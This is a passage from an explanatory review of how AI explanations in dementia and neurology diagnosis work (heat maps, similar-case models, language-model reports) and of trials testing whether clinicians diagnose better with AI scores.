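Most models that produce heat maps are convolutional neural networks. These networks slide small filters over the scan. Each filter produces a feature map, which is a grid showing where a certain pattern occurs. Later layers combine these patterns on coarser grids, and the final layers turn the combined patterns into a score.

Grad-CAM, one of the most widely used methods, usually starts from the last set of feature maps. For each one, the software calculates the gradient, which is how much the score would rise if the values in that map rose slightly. It uses the average gradient as a weight w, adds up the weighted maps and replaces negative totals with zero:

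heat = max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …),

where A₁ and A₂ are the values of the feature maps at one location. With weights of 0.5 and −0.3, a location with values of 2 and 1 gets a heat of 0.7. A location with values of 1 and 3 has a total of −0.4, so its heat is 0.

Grad-CAM produces a coarse grid of values, which the software then stretches over the scan, making the map look more precise than it is. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Böhle, Eitel and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that shrinks each side of the scan about twelvefold before its last convolutional layer. One Grad-CAM value from that network would cover a cube roughly 12 millimetres wide, about the width of the hippocampus.

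Other gradient methods calculate how much a small change in each individual voxel would alter the score. Their maps tend to be speckled. SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by averaging the maps from many copies of the scan, each with different random noise added.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output score among the voxels of the scan. If the score is 0.80 and two units in the previous layer contributed to it in a ratio of 3 to 1, they receive 0.60 and 0.20. The software then divides these amounts among the units one layer further back, and continues until it reaches the voxels. The total stays the same at every layer, so the voxel values add up to the output score, as *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease detection* explains.

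A setting called β controls how LRP treats evidence against the disease. With β = 0.5, the first step would give 1.20 to the units that raised the score and −0.40 to those that lowered it, for the same total of 0.80. With β = 0, only positive contributions appear. Böhle and colleagues mainly used this setting, so their maps could not show a healthy-looking hippocampus as evidence against Alzheimer's disease.

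### What the colours mean

Bright colours mark voxels that the method estimates had a large influence on the score. The method does not identify infection or damage, but even researchers sometimes read the bright areas as diseased tissue. For example, a figure caption in *Convolutional neural network based data interpretable framework for Alzheimer’s treatment planning* describes the red areas as the patients' "infected regions".

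Visible damage can even count against a diagnosis. *Uncovering convolutional neural network decisions for diagnosing multiple sclerosis on conventional MRI* shows LRP maps of four patients whom a network had correctly classified with high scores. Some lesions beside the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, had negative values, meaning they lowered the score. Lesions elsewhere often had negative or near-zero values. A clinician who looked for disease only in the coloured areas would have missed them.

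The amount of colour also depends on the display. In maps for individual patients, Böhle and colleagues left values below the 90th percentile of the average Alzheimer's map transparent, and showed everything above the 99.5th percentile in the same yellow. A lower threshold would have coloured more of the brain without changing the model. If software scales each map to its own maximum, the map of a patient with a score of 0.05 can be as bright as that of a patient with a score of 0.95.

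A heat map can highlight medically sensible areas even when the score is wrong. In a study by Böhle and colleagues, LRP maps showed some relevance for Alzheimer's disease in virtually everyone, including healthy people. When the network wrongly classified healthy people as having the disease, the maps highlighted much the same areas as in real patients, though less strongly.

Guided backpropagation, a gradient method, produced its brightest maps for people whom the network had misclassified. Böhle and colleagues suggest that small changes could easily have reversed these classifications. A gradient map shows where a change would affect the score most, not what produced the score.

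Neither type of map shows why an area mattered. The network may have responded to shrinkage, an unusual shape or a combination of two regions. It may also have used a healthy region for context, for example to adjust for head size.

### Comparing heat maps with known atrophy

Heat maps from Alzheimer's models often highlight the areas doctors would expect. The review *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* describes three studies whose maps all highlighted the hippocampi and other parts of the temporal lobe. This agreement is weaker than it sounds, because two of the studies may have used largely the same scans. The review lists 344 participants from the ADNI research cohort for each.

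Wang, Honnorat and colleagues (2022), in *Deep neural network heatmaps capture Alzheimer's disease patterns*, measured the agreement. They trained a network on scans from 250 people with Alzheimer's disease and 252 controls, and compared its heat maps with a map of brain shrinkage compiled from 77 other studies. Their measure was the Dice overlap:

Dice = 2 × shared volume / (volume of first area + volume of second area).

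Dice overlap is 0 if two areas do not overlap at all and 1 if they coincide. At 0.55, two areas of equal size share just over half of their volume. Integrated gradients scored highest at 0.55, compared with 0.54 for Guided Grad-CAM (a sharper variant of Grad-CAM) and 0.50 for LRP. The weights of a simple linear model reached 0.48, so the heat maps added fairly little.

These figures are also the methods' best results under favourable conditions. Wang and colleagues averaged the maps of all 502 people, tried 850 combinations of smoothing and threshold for each method, and reported the combination that best fitted the shrinkage map. A single patient's map would probably agree less well.

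Individual maps can differ greatly. Böhle and colleagues show two patients whom the network classified as having Alzheimer's disease with scores above 90%. The relevance lay mainly in the temporal lobe in one patient, while frontal areas were prominent in the other. Among correctly classified patients, those with a smaller hippocampus tended to have more LRP relevance there (a correlation of −0.56). This suggests that the maps reflect real differences between patients, but hippocampus size leaves about two thirds of the variation in relevance there unexplained.

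A heat map is plausible if it agrees with medical knowledge, but it is faithful only if it reflects what the model computed. A map can be plausible without being faithful because parts of the brain shrink together. For example, a network might estimate the state of the hippocampus from the size of the ventricles, which grow as surrounding tissue disappears. A map that highlighted the hippocampus would then be plausible but unfaithful. An implausible map can also be faithful, since a bright patch at the edge of the image might correctly show that the model relies on a scanner artefact.

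### Testing whether a map is faithful

One test replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers. This removes what the model learned about Alzheimer's disease, so the heat map should look quite different. If the map hardly changes, it probably shows features of the scan, such as edges, instead of the model's calculation. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, describes earlier work in which some methods failed this test. Passing it rules out only the most basic failures, since a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong area.

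A second test replaces the highlighted area and recalculates the score. Suppose our patient's score falls from 0.80 to 0.55 when the software replaces her hippocampus with tissue from an average brain, but only to 0.78 when it replaces an area of the same size elsewhere. That would support a map centred on the hippocampus. The comparison area is essential because almost any alteration can change a score.

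The score also depends on what replaces the removed tissue. A black gap is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall simply because the scan looks unusual. Researchers can fill the gap with realistic tissue or retrain the model on the altered images. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* cites a study that used retraining and found several heat-map methods little better than a random ranking of the image points. It also notes that the result depends on how large the removed pieces are and on whether the score refers to the predicted or the correct diagnosis. Overlapping information is a problem here, as it is for lists of contributions. If the left and right hippocampus provide the model with the same information, removing one may barely lower the score.

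The third test is to repeat the scan. If a patient has two scans within a few days, her brain will have hardly changed, so neither the score nor the map should change much. If the score stays at 0.80 but the bright area moves from the temporal to the frontal lobe, her neurologist should not attach any meaning to its location. This is a realistic concern, because *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* also cites experiments in which changes too small for a person to see altered the maps. A stable map may still be unfaithful, because a method that only traces the edges of the ventricles would produce similar maps from both scans.

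### Brain scans with a known answer

A heat map is easier to judge when researchers know in advance which area the model must have used. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) set up such a case in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, using MRI scans from about 45,000 UK Biobank participants. They trained networks to predict measurements of single brain regions, such as hippocampal volume, after removing the part of each measurement that could be predicted from other regions.

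The researchers blanked out the region and retrained the network to confirm that the information lay where they intended. For the left hippocampus, the share of variation the network could predict fell from 72% to 4%. Blanking worked less well for the brain stem, where 31% remained predictable. For most regions, though, any strong colour outside the region had to be an error of the heat-map method.

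Grad-CAM often failed to rank the correct region among the three most important, and its maps were diffuse or misplaced. LRP with standard settings regularly highlighted unrelated regions, apparently because it responded most to sharp contrasts such as those at the ventricle borders. SmoothGrad located the right region most consistently, including when the network estimated the extent of white matter lesions. The ranking reversed on ordinary photographs, so a method's good reputation in image recognition is no reason to trust it on brain scans.

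The methods also gave contradictory results on the same model. Siegel and colleagues applied them to a network that estimates age from brain scans. LRP suggested that the network relied on the ventricles more in people with multiple sclerosis than in healthy people, while SmoothGrad suggested that it relied on them less. A clinician who saw only one of these maps would have no reason to suspect a problem.

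These results weaken the earlier evidence for LRP in Alzheimer's disease. Kerstin Ritter was a senior author on both the 2025 study and the 2019 study by Böhle and colleagues. Wang and colleagues had obtained a moderate overlap with LRP, but they had removed the ventricles from their scans, which may have prevented some of LRP's errors.

SmoothGrad is currently the best-supported choice for structural MRI, but Siegel and colleagues mainly used one type of network and did not test a model that diagnoses Alzheimer's disease. SmoothGrad's maps were also less precise for complicated patterns in individual patients. A neurologist can use a map to spot gross errors, such as bright colour over a movement artefact, but should not use it to decide where a patient's disease is.

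### Explaining a score with similar cases

Some models explain a score by showing stored cases that resemble the new one. The best-described examples in neurology analyze electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of the brain's electrical activity. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022) presents a model of this kind for intensive care, where clinicians must distinguish seizures from similar but less clear-cut patterns.

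The model first converts a 50-second recording into a list of 1,275 numbers. It compares this list with those of its prototypes, which are real recordings that at least 20 experts had labelled. The smaller the angle between two lists, the higher the similarity score. For each of six categories, the model multiplies each score by a number for how strongly that prototype belongs to the category, then adds up the results. It converts the six totals into probabilities. Some prototypes lie between two categories because many real recordings do.

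The screen shows the three most important prototypes next to the patient's recording, and how much each contributed to the result. These comparisons are part of the calculation, unlike a heat map added afterwards, so they accurately explain this step. How the model converts a recording into 1,275 numbers remains opaque. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians must infer whether two recordings were rated as similar because of the height of the waves, their spacing or something else.

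*This EEG Looks Like These EEGs* (Tang, Donnelly and colleagues, 2025) describes a later model that uses even simpler arithmetic to score one-second recordings for epileptic spikes. Eight experts had judged each stored recording, and its label is the share who saw a spike. The score for a new recording is the average label of the ten most similar stored recordings. If six have a label of 1, two have 0.75 and two have 0.25, the score is (6 + 1.5 + 0.5) / 10 = 0.80.

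Tang and colleagues also asked five specialists to rank four possible matches for each of 100 recordings by similarity, without telling them how each match had been chosen. The new model's match came first in 47% of rankings. An earlier type of prototype model came first in only 5%, less often than a recording chosen at random from those with the same label (10%). The earlier model's AUROC was still 0.87, almost the same as the new model's 0.88, so a model can classify well while showing examples that experts find unconvincing. All the test recordings contained clear spikes, so the results may be worse in doubtful cases, where clinicians need the most help.

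If a dementia tool worked this way, our patient's neurologist should look at the similar cases as well as their diagnoses. The software will always find ten nearest cases, even for a patient who resembles nobody in its database. The recorded diagnoses may also be uncertain. In the data that Barnett and colleagues used, two experts chose the same category for a recording only 52% of the time on average. The base rate of Alzheimer's disease also differs between clinics, so if eight of the ten similar cases had the disease, the patient's probability of having it is not necessarily 80%.

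### Explanations written by language models

A language model can turn a score and a list of contributions into a readable report. *DiagnoLLM* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for Alzheimer's disease. A small neural network first calculates the probability. The system then uses integrated gradients to select the five most influential inputs, and gives these to a language model with their values, contributions and reference ranges. The language model writes a yes-or-no conclusion, a justification and suggested next steps, with separate versions for clinicians and patients.

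Three raters with clinical training rated 60 such reports in a simulated study that involved no actual care. They agreed with every conclusion and judged that 94% of the reports offered useful next steps. But only 45% of the reports named the key inputs, and only 17.5% connected the evidence to the conclusion coherently. One report mentioned only the patient's age, although other inputs had influenced the score more. The abstract describes the reports as "accurate, actionable", but the ratings support "actionable" much better than "accurate".

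The study did not ask raters whether a report contained reasons that played no part in the score. Such reasons can easily appear because the language model also draws on general medical knowledge, and the developers give it background on genes such as *APOE*. For one *APOE*-positive patient, Xu and colleagues describe high triglycerides and low albumin as risk factors that are stronger in carriers. Even if that is medically correct, a list of separate contributions can't show whether the network's score reflected this interaction.

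In another experiment, Xu and colleagues had the language model diagnose patients itself. They selected 100 samples from people with Alzheimer's disease in which the recorded effect of a genetic variant was negative. The neural network classified 89% correctly and the language model 39%. The language model often erred because it treated the minus sign as evidence against the disease and ignored the uncertainty of the value. If it weighs evidence so differently from the network, the reasons it gives may not be the network's, even when they agree on the diagnosis.

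A clinician can check a report sentence by sentence. Suppose the report explains our patient's score of 0.80 from the opaque model in the previous section. That model used only a blood marker, which contributed 0.275 to the score, and a memory test, which contributed 0.125.

| Sentence in the report | What her neurologist finds | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| "The raised blood marker was the main reason for the high score." | It made the largest contribution. | Supported |
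| "Recalling only two of ten words raised the score further." | The memory test did raise the score, but she recalled four words. | Wrong value |
| "Shrinkage of the hippocampus also contributed." | The model received no scan. | Invented reason |
| "An amyloid PET scan should be considered." | This is advice and does not explain the score. | Judge it on medical grounds |

The third sentence is the most dangerous because it sounds like independent support. The patient may have a small hippocampus, but it played no part in the score. The neurologist can also check the report as they would a list of contributions, by running the model again without an input. If the score does not fall to 0.70 without the memory test, the report or the list behind it is wrong.

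### Quick checks for each type of explanation

| Type of explanation | Question it answers | Quick check | Commonest misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of contributions | How much did each result raise or lower the score compared with a baseline? | Add the contributions to the baseline and compare the total with the score. | The top result caused the disease. |
| Grad-CAM map | Roughly where did the scan contain patterns that raised the score? | Ask whether the method has located known regions in brain scans. | The bright area is the exact site of the disease. |
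| Voxel gradient map, such as SmoothGrad | Where would a small change in the scan alter the score most? | Compare maps from two scans taken within a few days. | Bright tissue is damaged tissue. |
| LRP map | How does the score divide among the voxels? | Look for colour that merely follows the ventricles or other sharp edges. | Uncoloured tissue is healthy. |
| Similar cases | Which stored cases does the model consider most like this patient? | Open the cases and judge whether they resemble her. | She has the same disease because the cases look alike. |
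| Written report | How can the score and its main inputs be put into words? | Trace each reason to an input and its contribution. | A fluent reason is one that the model used. |

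## What happened when clinicians were given a score

A clinician can fully understand a score and its explanation and still diagnose no better with them. To test whether a score helps, researchers have to compare clinicians' judgements with and without it, and check both against what the patient later proves to have. Few studies in neurology have done this. For dementia, the most informative are two trials of PredictND, the tool built on the Disease State Index.

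### Two predictions for every patient

Bruun and colleagues recruited patients at four European memory clinics in 2015 and 2016 and analysed 429 of them, 230 with subjective cognitive decline and 199 with MCI. For each patient, one of eight clinicians studied the history, tests and scans and predicted whether the patient would progress from subjective decline to MCI or dementia, or from MCI to dementia. The clinician also rated their confidence from 0 to 100%. Later, the same clinician reviewed the same results with PredictND's index and coloured boxes and made a second prediction. A clinician who did not know the predictions made the follow-up diagnosis. After an average of 1.7 years, 84 patients had progressed.

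With the tool, the clinicians changed their predictions for 56 patients, 29 for the better and 27 for the worse. The number of correct predictions rose from 328 to 330 (76% to 77%), a difference well within chance.

The clinicians made almost the same number of mistakes with the tool as without it, but the kind of mistake shifted. Of the 84 patients who progressed, they identified 56 without the tool and 50 with it, so sensitivity fell from 67% to 60%. Of the 345 who remained stable, they were right about 272 without the tool and 280 with it. The tool seems to have made them slightly more likely to predict that a patient would remain stable, although differences of six and eight patients could be chance. If the shift is real, fewer patients will worry over a false alarm, but more of those who decline may miss closer follow-up.

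Accuracy is a poor measure when most patients stay stable. A clinician who predicted that every patient would stay stable would have been right in 345 of 429 cases (80%), more often than the clinicians with the tool (77%) or the tool alone (79%), but would have missed all 84 patients who progressed. The average of sensitivity and specificity corrects for this, because it gives such a clinician only 50%. By that measure, the clinicians scored 73% alone and 70% with the tool, and the tool alone scored 73%. The clinicians and the tool both predicted progression better than chance, but the clinicians' predictions did not improve when they used the tool.

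### More confident, but no more accurate

Clinicians' confidence rose by an average of 4 points. It rose by 5 points when the prediction was right and by 2 when it was wrong, though the 2-point rise could be due to chance. The difference looks like a good sign, since confidence should rise more when it is justified.

The clinicians' confidence ratings were less encouraging. They rated their confidence as low, moderate or high, and the rating rose for 106 patients after they used PredictND. Bruun and colleagues report that the prediction was correct in 78% of these cases, compared with 77% of all predictions made with the tool, so predictions were hardly more likely to be correct when confidence had risen. When the rating fell, 25 of 38 predictions (66%) were correct. A fall in confidence may therefore have been a better guide to accuracy than a rise, though 38 patients are too few to be certain.

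The clinicians responded sensibly to how clear the index was. Their confidence rose by 7 points when it was close to 0 or 1 and fell by 2 points when it was in the middle, though the fall could have been due to chance. One patient was a 46-year-old man with word-finding problems and a family history of early dementia. His clinician was 55% confident that he would remain stable before seeing his index of 0.06, and 80% confident afterwards. He was still stable 18 months later.

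### Clear cases and unclear ones

PredictND was most accurate when its index was extreme (0.2 or lower, or 0.8 or higher), as it was for 203 patients. For these patients, clinicians were right 90% of the time on their own and 93% with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance. The tool alone was right 96% of the time, significantly more often than clinicians without it.

| Patients with an extreme index | Clinician alone | Clinician with tool | Tool alone |
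|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly predicted to progress (of 18) | 12 | 11 | 14 |
| Wrongly predicted to progress (of 185) | 15 | 8 | 4 |

Bruun and colleagues conclude that the clinicians could have trusted the tool more in these cases. Following it would have cut the false alarms from 15 to 4, which supports trusting it more when reassuring patients. The evidence for trusting it more to detect decline comes from only two or three patients.

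Clinicians also needed more help with the middle group than with the clear cases. Of the 84 patients who progressed, only 18 had an extreme index, and the other 66 were among the 226 patients in between. In that middle group, clinicians made four fewer correct predictions with the tool than without it, which cancelled most of the gain of six in the clear cases. A memory clinic that adopted PredictND on this evidence could reasonably use a very low index to support a decision to reassure a patient, but it should not expect much help from an index of 0.4 or 0.6.

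### What a control group would have added

Every patient's second assessment used the tool, so some of the 56 changes may have come from simply looking at the case again. For a quarter of the patients, at least 123 days separated the two assessments, long enough for a clinician to forget details or weigh the same facts differently. For at least another quarter, the second assessment was on the same day. A clinician who has just written down a prediction may be reluctant to reverse it, which would make the tool look less influential than it is. Randomly assigning half the patients to a second assessment without PredictND would have separated the tool's effect from these influences.

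The follow-up was also short for a disease that develops over many years. The clinician assessing the 76-year-old woman with an index of 0.51 first expected her to remain stable, but switched to Alzheimer's dementia after using the tool. She developed it only after the study had ended, so the change counted as a mistake. Longer follow-up might also have shown that some of the other 26 changes for the worse were right and some of the 29 changes for the better were wrong.

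PredictND was also at a disadvantage because its developers had trained the index to separate people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy controls, but 24 of the 84 patients who progressed developed another or a mixed form of dementia. When Bruun and colleagues left these patients out, the gain in accuracy grew from 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points, which was still small enough to be due to chance.

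Two of the paper's authors worked for Combinostics, the company that went on to sell the tool. This would be more worrying if the study had found a large benefit, since a company has little reason to invent a disappointing result. But their affiliation may have affected the emphasis. The abstract concludes that the tool increased confidence and has the potential to improve predictions in clearer cases, and it mentions the unchanged accuracy only in the results.

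### The companion study on causes of dementia

*Impact of a Clinical Decision Support Tool on Dementia Diagnostics* (2019) used the same before-and-after design to test whether PredictND helps clinicians identify the cause of a patient's symptoms. The tool calculated an index for each of five groups: Alzheimer's disease, vascular dementia, Lewy body dementia, frontotemporal dementia and subjective cognitive decline. Of 779 patients, 747 completed the follow-up, and their later diagnoses served as the reference standard.

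When given a score, clinicians changed 13% of their diagnoses. Their accuracy did not change significantly, but their confidence rose by 3 points. When a clinician switched to the correct diagnosis, confidence rose by 7 points.

The study provided little evidence about the diseases that are hardest to recognise. According to the review *Potential New Approaches for Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementias* (Turner, Stubbs and colleagues, 2020), it included 138 people with Alzheimer's disease but only 34 with frontotemporal dementia, 23 with vascular dementia and 20 with Lewy body dementia. If the tool had corrected the diagnosis of five of those 20 people, overall accuracy would have risen by less than one percentage point.

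Turner and colleagues take the increase in confidence as a sign that such tools may assist clinical decisions. That is doubtful if accuracy stays the same. A more confident neurologist may explain a diagnosis more clearly and spare the patient a needless lumbar puncture, but she may also stop investigating too early when the diagnosis is wrong. Neither study measured these effects.

### Averaging neurologists with a model

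The neurologists did not use the Boston model, so the far larger gain that Xue and colleagues report, a 26% increase in the neurologists' AUROC, does not show that the model helped them.

Twelve neurologists reviewed 100 past cases, including 15 people with normal cognition, 15 with MCI and seven for each cause of dementia. They had the medical history, the cognitive tests and, where available, MRI scans. They rated each of the thirteen possible diagnoses from 0 to 100. The researchers then averaged each rating with the model's probability and called the result an "AI-augmented" assessment. No neurologist revised a rating after seeing the model's probability.

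Averaging a neurologist's ratings with the model's scores can improve the ranking of patients even if the neurologist doesn't change their mind. Suppose the neurologist gives a rating for Lewy body dementia of 30 out of 100 to a patient who has it and 40 to a patient who doesn't, which puts them in the wrong order. If the model's scores are 0.90 and 0.10, the averages are 0.60 and 0.25. The order is now right, so the AUROC rises.

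The 26% is also a relative increase, so it would raise an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.88. A neurologist with an AUROC of 0.80 could not improve by 26%, because the maximum is 1. The largest gains were for prion disease (73%) and traumatic brain injury (72%). Increases that large are possible only from an AUROC of about 0.58 or less, so the neurologists' ratings for these two causes were little better than random.

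The average counts every diagnosis equally, so these rare causes affect it heavily. Xue and colleagues' records included 17,346 people with Alzheimer's disease and 114 with prion disease. For Alzheimer's and Lewy body dementia, the neurologists' ratings already agreed closely with the model's (correlations above 0.7), which leaves less room for improvement. The average gain per patient would therefore probably be much smaller in an ordinary memory clinic.

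Seven neuroradiologists took a similar test with 70 dementia cases, using only the MRI scans and each patient's age, gender, race and education. Averaging their ratings with the model's probabilities raised the AUROC by 17%. The largest gain was again for prion disease.

The calculation does show that the model and the doctors make somewhat different errors, since averaging identical errors would change nothing. A clinic could use the method as it stands by recording a neurologist's rating before she sees the score and letting software combine the two. The case for this would be stronger if the combined rating were also compared with the model alone, which might have done just as well, and with the average of two neurologists, since a colleague's second opinion also cancels out some errors. All the cases came from the same collection of research centres that supplied most of the training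 data, so the model could have learned how those centres assign diagnoses.

The study cannot show how a neurologist would use the model's output, because averaging always gives her judgement and the score equal weight. In practice, she might ignore a score that differs from her own judgement, or adopt it completely, and she might do either in the wrong cases. The PredictND clinicians used the tool and still did worse than the tool alone when its index was extreme.

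### Blood scores: changed decisions and better ones

Studies of blood scores have mostly measured whether clinicians change their plans after seeing the result. C2N Diagnostics, the maker of PrecivityAD2, has run two such studies, QUIP I and QUIP II.

QUIP I tested the company's first product, PrecivityAD, which combines the ratio of two forms of amyloid-beta with the patient's age and type of apolipoprotein E, the protein that the *APOE* gene encodes. In *A blood biomarker test for brain amyloid impacts the clinical evaluation*, Monane, Johnson and colleagues report results for 347 patients of neurologists and other specialists. The score was low for 133 patients, intermediate for 52 and high for 162. The clinicians estimated the probability of Alzheimer's disease before and after seeing the score. Their average estimate fell from 58% to 23% for patients with a low score and rose from 71%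 to 89% for those with a high one. Drug treatment for Alzheimer's disease fell by 46% in the low-score group and rose by 57% in the high-score group.

QUIP II, reported in *Clinical Utility of an Alzheimer’s Disease Blood Test Among Cognitively Impaired Patients* (Monane, Maraganore and colleagues, 2025), repeated the exercise with the earlier laboratory version of PrecivityAD2, which had a single cut-off at 48. The study followed 203 patients of 12 memory specialists at eight American sites. The specialists filled in a survey before and after the test about what they thought and planned.

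| | 104 patients with a negative score | 99 patients with a positive score |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of the probability of Alzheimer's disease | 53% → 11% | 65% → 93% |
| Patients with Alzheimer's drugs in the plan | 77 → 20 | 71 → 96 |
| Patients with a further amyloid test in the plan | 43 → 13 | 35 → 26 |

Care changed for 75% of patients. This includes any patient for whom the clinician's estimate crossed 50%, the planned drugs changed or the planned amyloid tests changed. Drug changes were the most common, in 59% of patients, and the estimate crossed 50% in 38%. The company had set 20% as the threshold for a clinically meaningful result.

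A high rate of change is not evidence of better care. If the laboratory had accidentally swapped the patients' reports, clinicians who believed them would still have revised many estimates and prescriptions, and the study could still have reached its 20% threshold. To find out whether the changes were improvements, C2N would have needed to give every patient an amyloid PET scan or a spinal-fluid test and compare the clinicians' estimates with the results.

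In the development study, 90% of positive results and 87% of negative results agreed with PET. If the test was equally accurate in QUIP II, about 10 of the 99 patients with a positive score had no amyloid, and about 14 of the 104 with a negative score did. Clinicians planned Alzheimer's drugs for nearly everyone with a positive score. They planned a further amyloid test for only about a quarter of those patients, and for one in eight of those with a negative score. Most of these errors would therefore have gone undiscovered for some time.

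The specialists also came to rely almost entirely on the score. Before the test, the correlation between their estimates and the scores was 0.29. Afterwards it was 0.95, and each additional point in the score went with a rise of 1.1 points in the estimate. The score accounted for about 90% of the variation in their final estimates, which left very little to be explained by the history, the examination and the MRI scan.

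On average, the specialists' estimates were close to the probabilities implied by the test's accuracy. After a positive result, the probability of amyloid was 90%, and the specialists estimated 93%. After a negative result, it was 13%, and they estimated 11%. But they were estimating the probability of Alzheimer's disease, not of amyloid, so their estimate after a positive result should have been below 90%. An estimate of 93% was reasonable only if they defined the disease by its biology alone, which is how 2024 criteria cited by Monane and colleagues define it.

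QUIP II had no control group, and it recorded clinicians' intentions rather than their later actions. It also excluded patients whose symptoms probably had another cause, who are the most likely to be harmed by a misleading positive result. C2N paid for the study and helped draft the paper, and several authors held a stake in the company. *Implementation of an Alzheimer’s Disease Blood Test* describes a follow-up survey of the eight site directors about adopting the test, but eight doctors who had agreed to take part in the manufacturer's study can't represent memory specialists in general.

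### A randomised trial with virtual patients

A trial presented in London in July 2026 had a control group. Practical Neurology's *Blood-Based Biomarker Testing Improves Neurologists' Diagnostic Concordance for Early Alzheimer's* (2026) reports that 142 American neurologists each worked through six simulated consultations, 852 in all, in two rounds. The virtual patients had early or moderate Alzheimer's disease, vascular dementia or hepatic encephalopathy (confusion caused by liver failure). In the second round, a randomly chosen group received the result of a blood test, the ratio of p-tau217 to Aβ42, at the start of each case. The other neurologists worked as usual and could order other blood tests.

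For early Alzheimer's disease, neurologists' agreement with the experts' diagnosis improved by 26 percentage points more in the group given the blood test result than in the group without it (p = 0.007). Because the neurologists were randomly assigned and the cases had a known answer, this is better evidence than QUIP II that a blood result can make diagnoses more accurate rather than just change them.

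This evidence still comes from simulated patients, and whoever writes a virtual case also decides what its blood test will show. If the results always pointed to the right diagnosis, the trial measured the benefit of a test that is never wrong. A more realistic trial would include a patient with kidney disease and a falsely high p-tau217, or one with vascular dementia who also has amyloid. The neurologists who followed the blood result most readily would then make the most mistakes.

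Practical Neurology also reports a larger improvement, of 35 percentage points, in consultations where the neurologist ordered no additional blood tests. In the same consultations, orders for PET scans or spinal-fluid tests fell by 24 points. These figures deserve less weight because the neurologists chose whether to order more tests after the randomisation. Those who ordered none may have differed between the groups, for instance by having easier cases or more confidence. Both results were also only just statistically significant. Representatives of Beckman Coulter Diagnostics, which makes laboratory tests, presented the trial.

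### A risk score in primary care

Specialists order the scores they look at, but in primary care, software can calculate a score for every older patient and alert the doctor when it is high. Boustani, Ben Miled and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Detection of Dementia in Primary Care*, tested this in nine clinics in low-income areas of Indianapolis. The 5,325 patients were aged 65 or over and had no recorded diagnosis of MCI or dementia.

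The researchers randomly assigned three clinics to each of three approaches. In the first group, doctors worked as usual. In the second, they received an alert if the Passive Digital Marker, a machine learning model that uses only existing health records, gave a risk above 59%. The alert named the features behind the result and recommended referral to a memory centre. The third group used the same alerts and the Quick Dementia Rating System, a ten-item questionnaire that patients could complete online in under three minutes.

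| Within 12 months | Usual care | Risk score alone | Risk score and questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,724 | 1,300 | 2,301 |
| New diagnosis of MCI or dementia | 12.4% | 10.3% | 15.4% |
| Tests or treatment related to such a diagnosis | 29.0% | 27.8% | 36.7% |

With the risk score alone, diagnoses were slightly less common than in usual care, but the difference could be due to chance. The explanation in the alert was evidently not enough to make doctors act on it. With the questionnaire added, the odds of a diagnosis were 31% higher than in usual care (confidence interval 5% to 64%). The share of patients with a diagnosis rose by 3 percentage points, or about a quarter. Halsey (2025) writes in *Digital Screening Tool Duo Shows Promise for ADRD Detection in Primary Care* that diagnoses increased by 31%, but that figure is the increase in odds.

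The reason the combination worked is unclear. According to Halsey, the researchers suspect that the questionnaire made doctors trust the risk score more. This is plausible, because a doctor may hesitate to refer someone based on an algorithm alone but take notice when the patient also reports problems.

The trial's figures make the simplest version of this explanation unlikely. Only 476 of the 2,301 patients in the combined group (21%) completed the questionnaire. Of the 1,825 who did not, 290 (15.9%) received a diagnosis, compared with 13.7% of those who did. The increase over usual care therefore also appeared in patients for whom the doctor had no questionnaire result. Perhaps doctors began to trust the other alerts after seeing questionnaires confirm a few. The questionnaire invitations may also have prompted patients to mention their memory, or the three clinics may have differed from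 the others in ways the researchers could not adjust for. One clinic in the group with the risk score alone had only 27 patients.

People with a high risk score were more likely to receive a diagnosis in all three groups, including usual care, where doctors never saw the score. The model can therefore identify patients at higher risk, but the score alone did not change what doctors did about them.

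Boustani and colleagues counted diagnosis codes in the health records and did not check them against an independent examination, so some of the additional diagnoses may have been wrong. They argue that more than half of older people with dementia in primary care never get a timely diagnosis, so many of the additional diagnoses were probably overdue. *Digital detection of dementia (D3)*, the trial's protocol, also describes a plan to include clinics in south Florida. Results from those clinics could show whether the benefit of the combination holds in a different health system.

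### AI reports in nerve and muscle testing

No randomised trial in dementia has compared how specialists diagnose real patients with and without AI. The closest is a trial in nerve and muscle testing, although its AI wrote a report instead of calculating a probability score. In these tests, a specialist interprets dozens of measurements of how well nerves conduct signals and how muscles respond.

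Gorenshtein, Weisblat and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Based EMG Reporting*, randomly assigned 200 patients at a hospital in Haifa to two groups. In one, a physician wrote the report as usual. In the other, several cooperating language models drafted the report and a physician revised it. The same three physicians rotated between the groups. Three other specialists graded each report from 0 to 1 for how completely it listed the findings and whether the diagnosis was right, without knowing which group it came from.

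The average grade was 0.94 in both groups. The AI drafts alone received 0.70. They correctly labelled 70 of 75 abnormal tests and 23 of 25 normal ones, but were much less reliable about the details.

The physicians repaired the drafts thoroughly, which is reassuring, because the grade of the final reports would have been closer to 0.70 if they had accepted the drafts uncritically. But the repaired reports were only as good as those the physicians wrote without help. The physicians shortened the drafts from an average of 205 words to 93 and cut the recommendations from 3.5 per report to 0.5. Some of the deleted recommendations were generic, such as advice to lose weight for every patient with a body mass index above 30.

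The three physicians rated their trust in the system at 3.7 out of 5, but its ease of use and its effect on their workload at only 1.7. Gorenshtein and colleagues nevertheless name low trust as a consistent barrier to using such systems. Their own survey suggests that the bigger problem was an awkward program, separate from the software in which the physicians normally wrote. Three respondents are too few to establish either explanation. The trial was also too small to rule out a modest benefit, and the grade without AI was already 0.94, so it could not have risen much.

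Gorenshtein and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that people working with AI often do worse than people or AI working alone. In their own trial, the physicians were better than the AI, so the best they could do was ignore its mistakes. In the clear PredictND cases, the tool was better than the clinicians, who would have gained by following it more often. To choose correctly between these approaches, a clinician needs to know how accurate the tool and her own judgement are in patients like the one in front of her.

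### Whether clinicians use the tool at all

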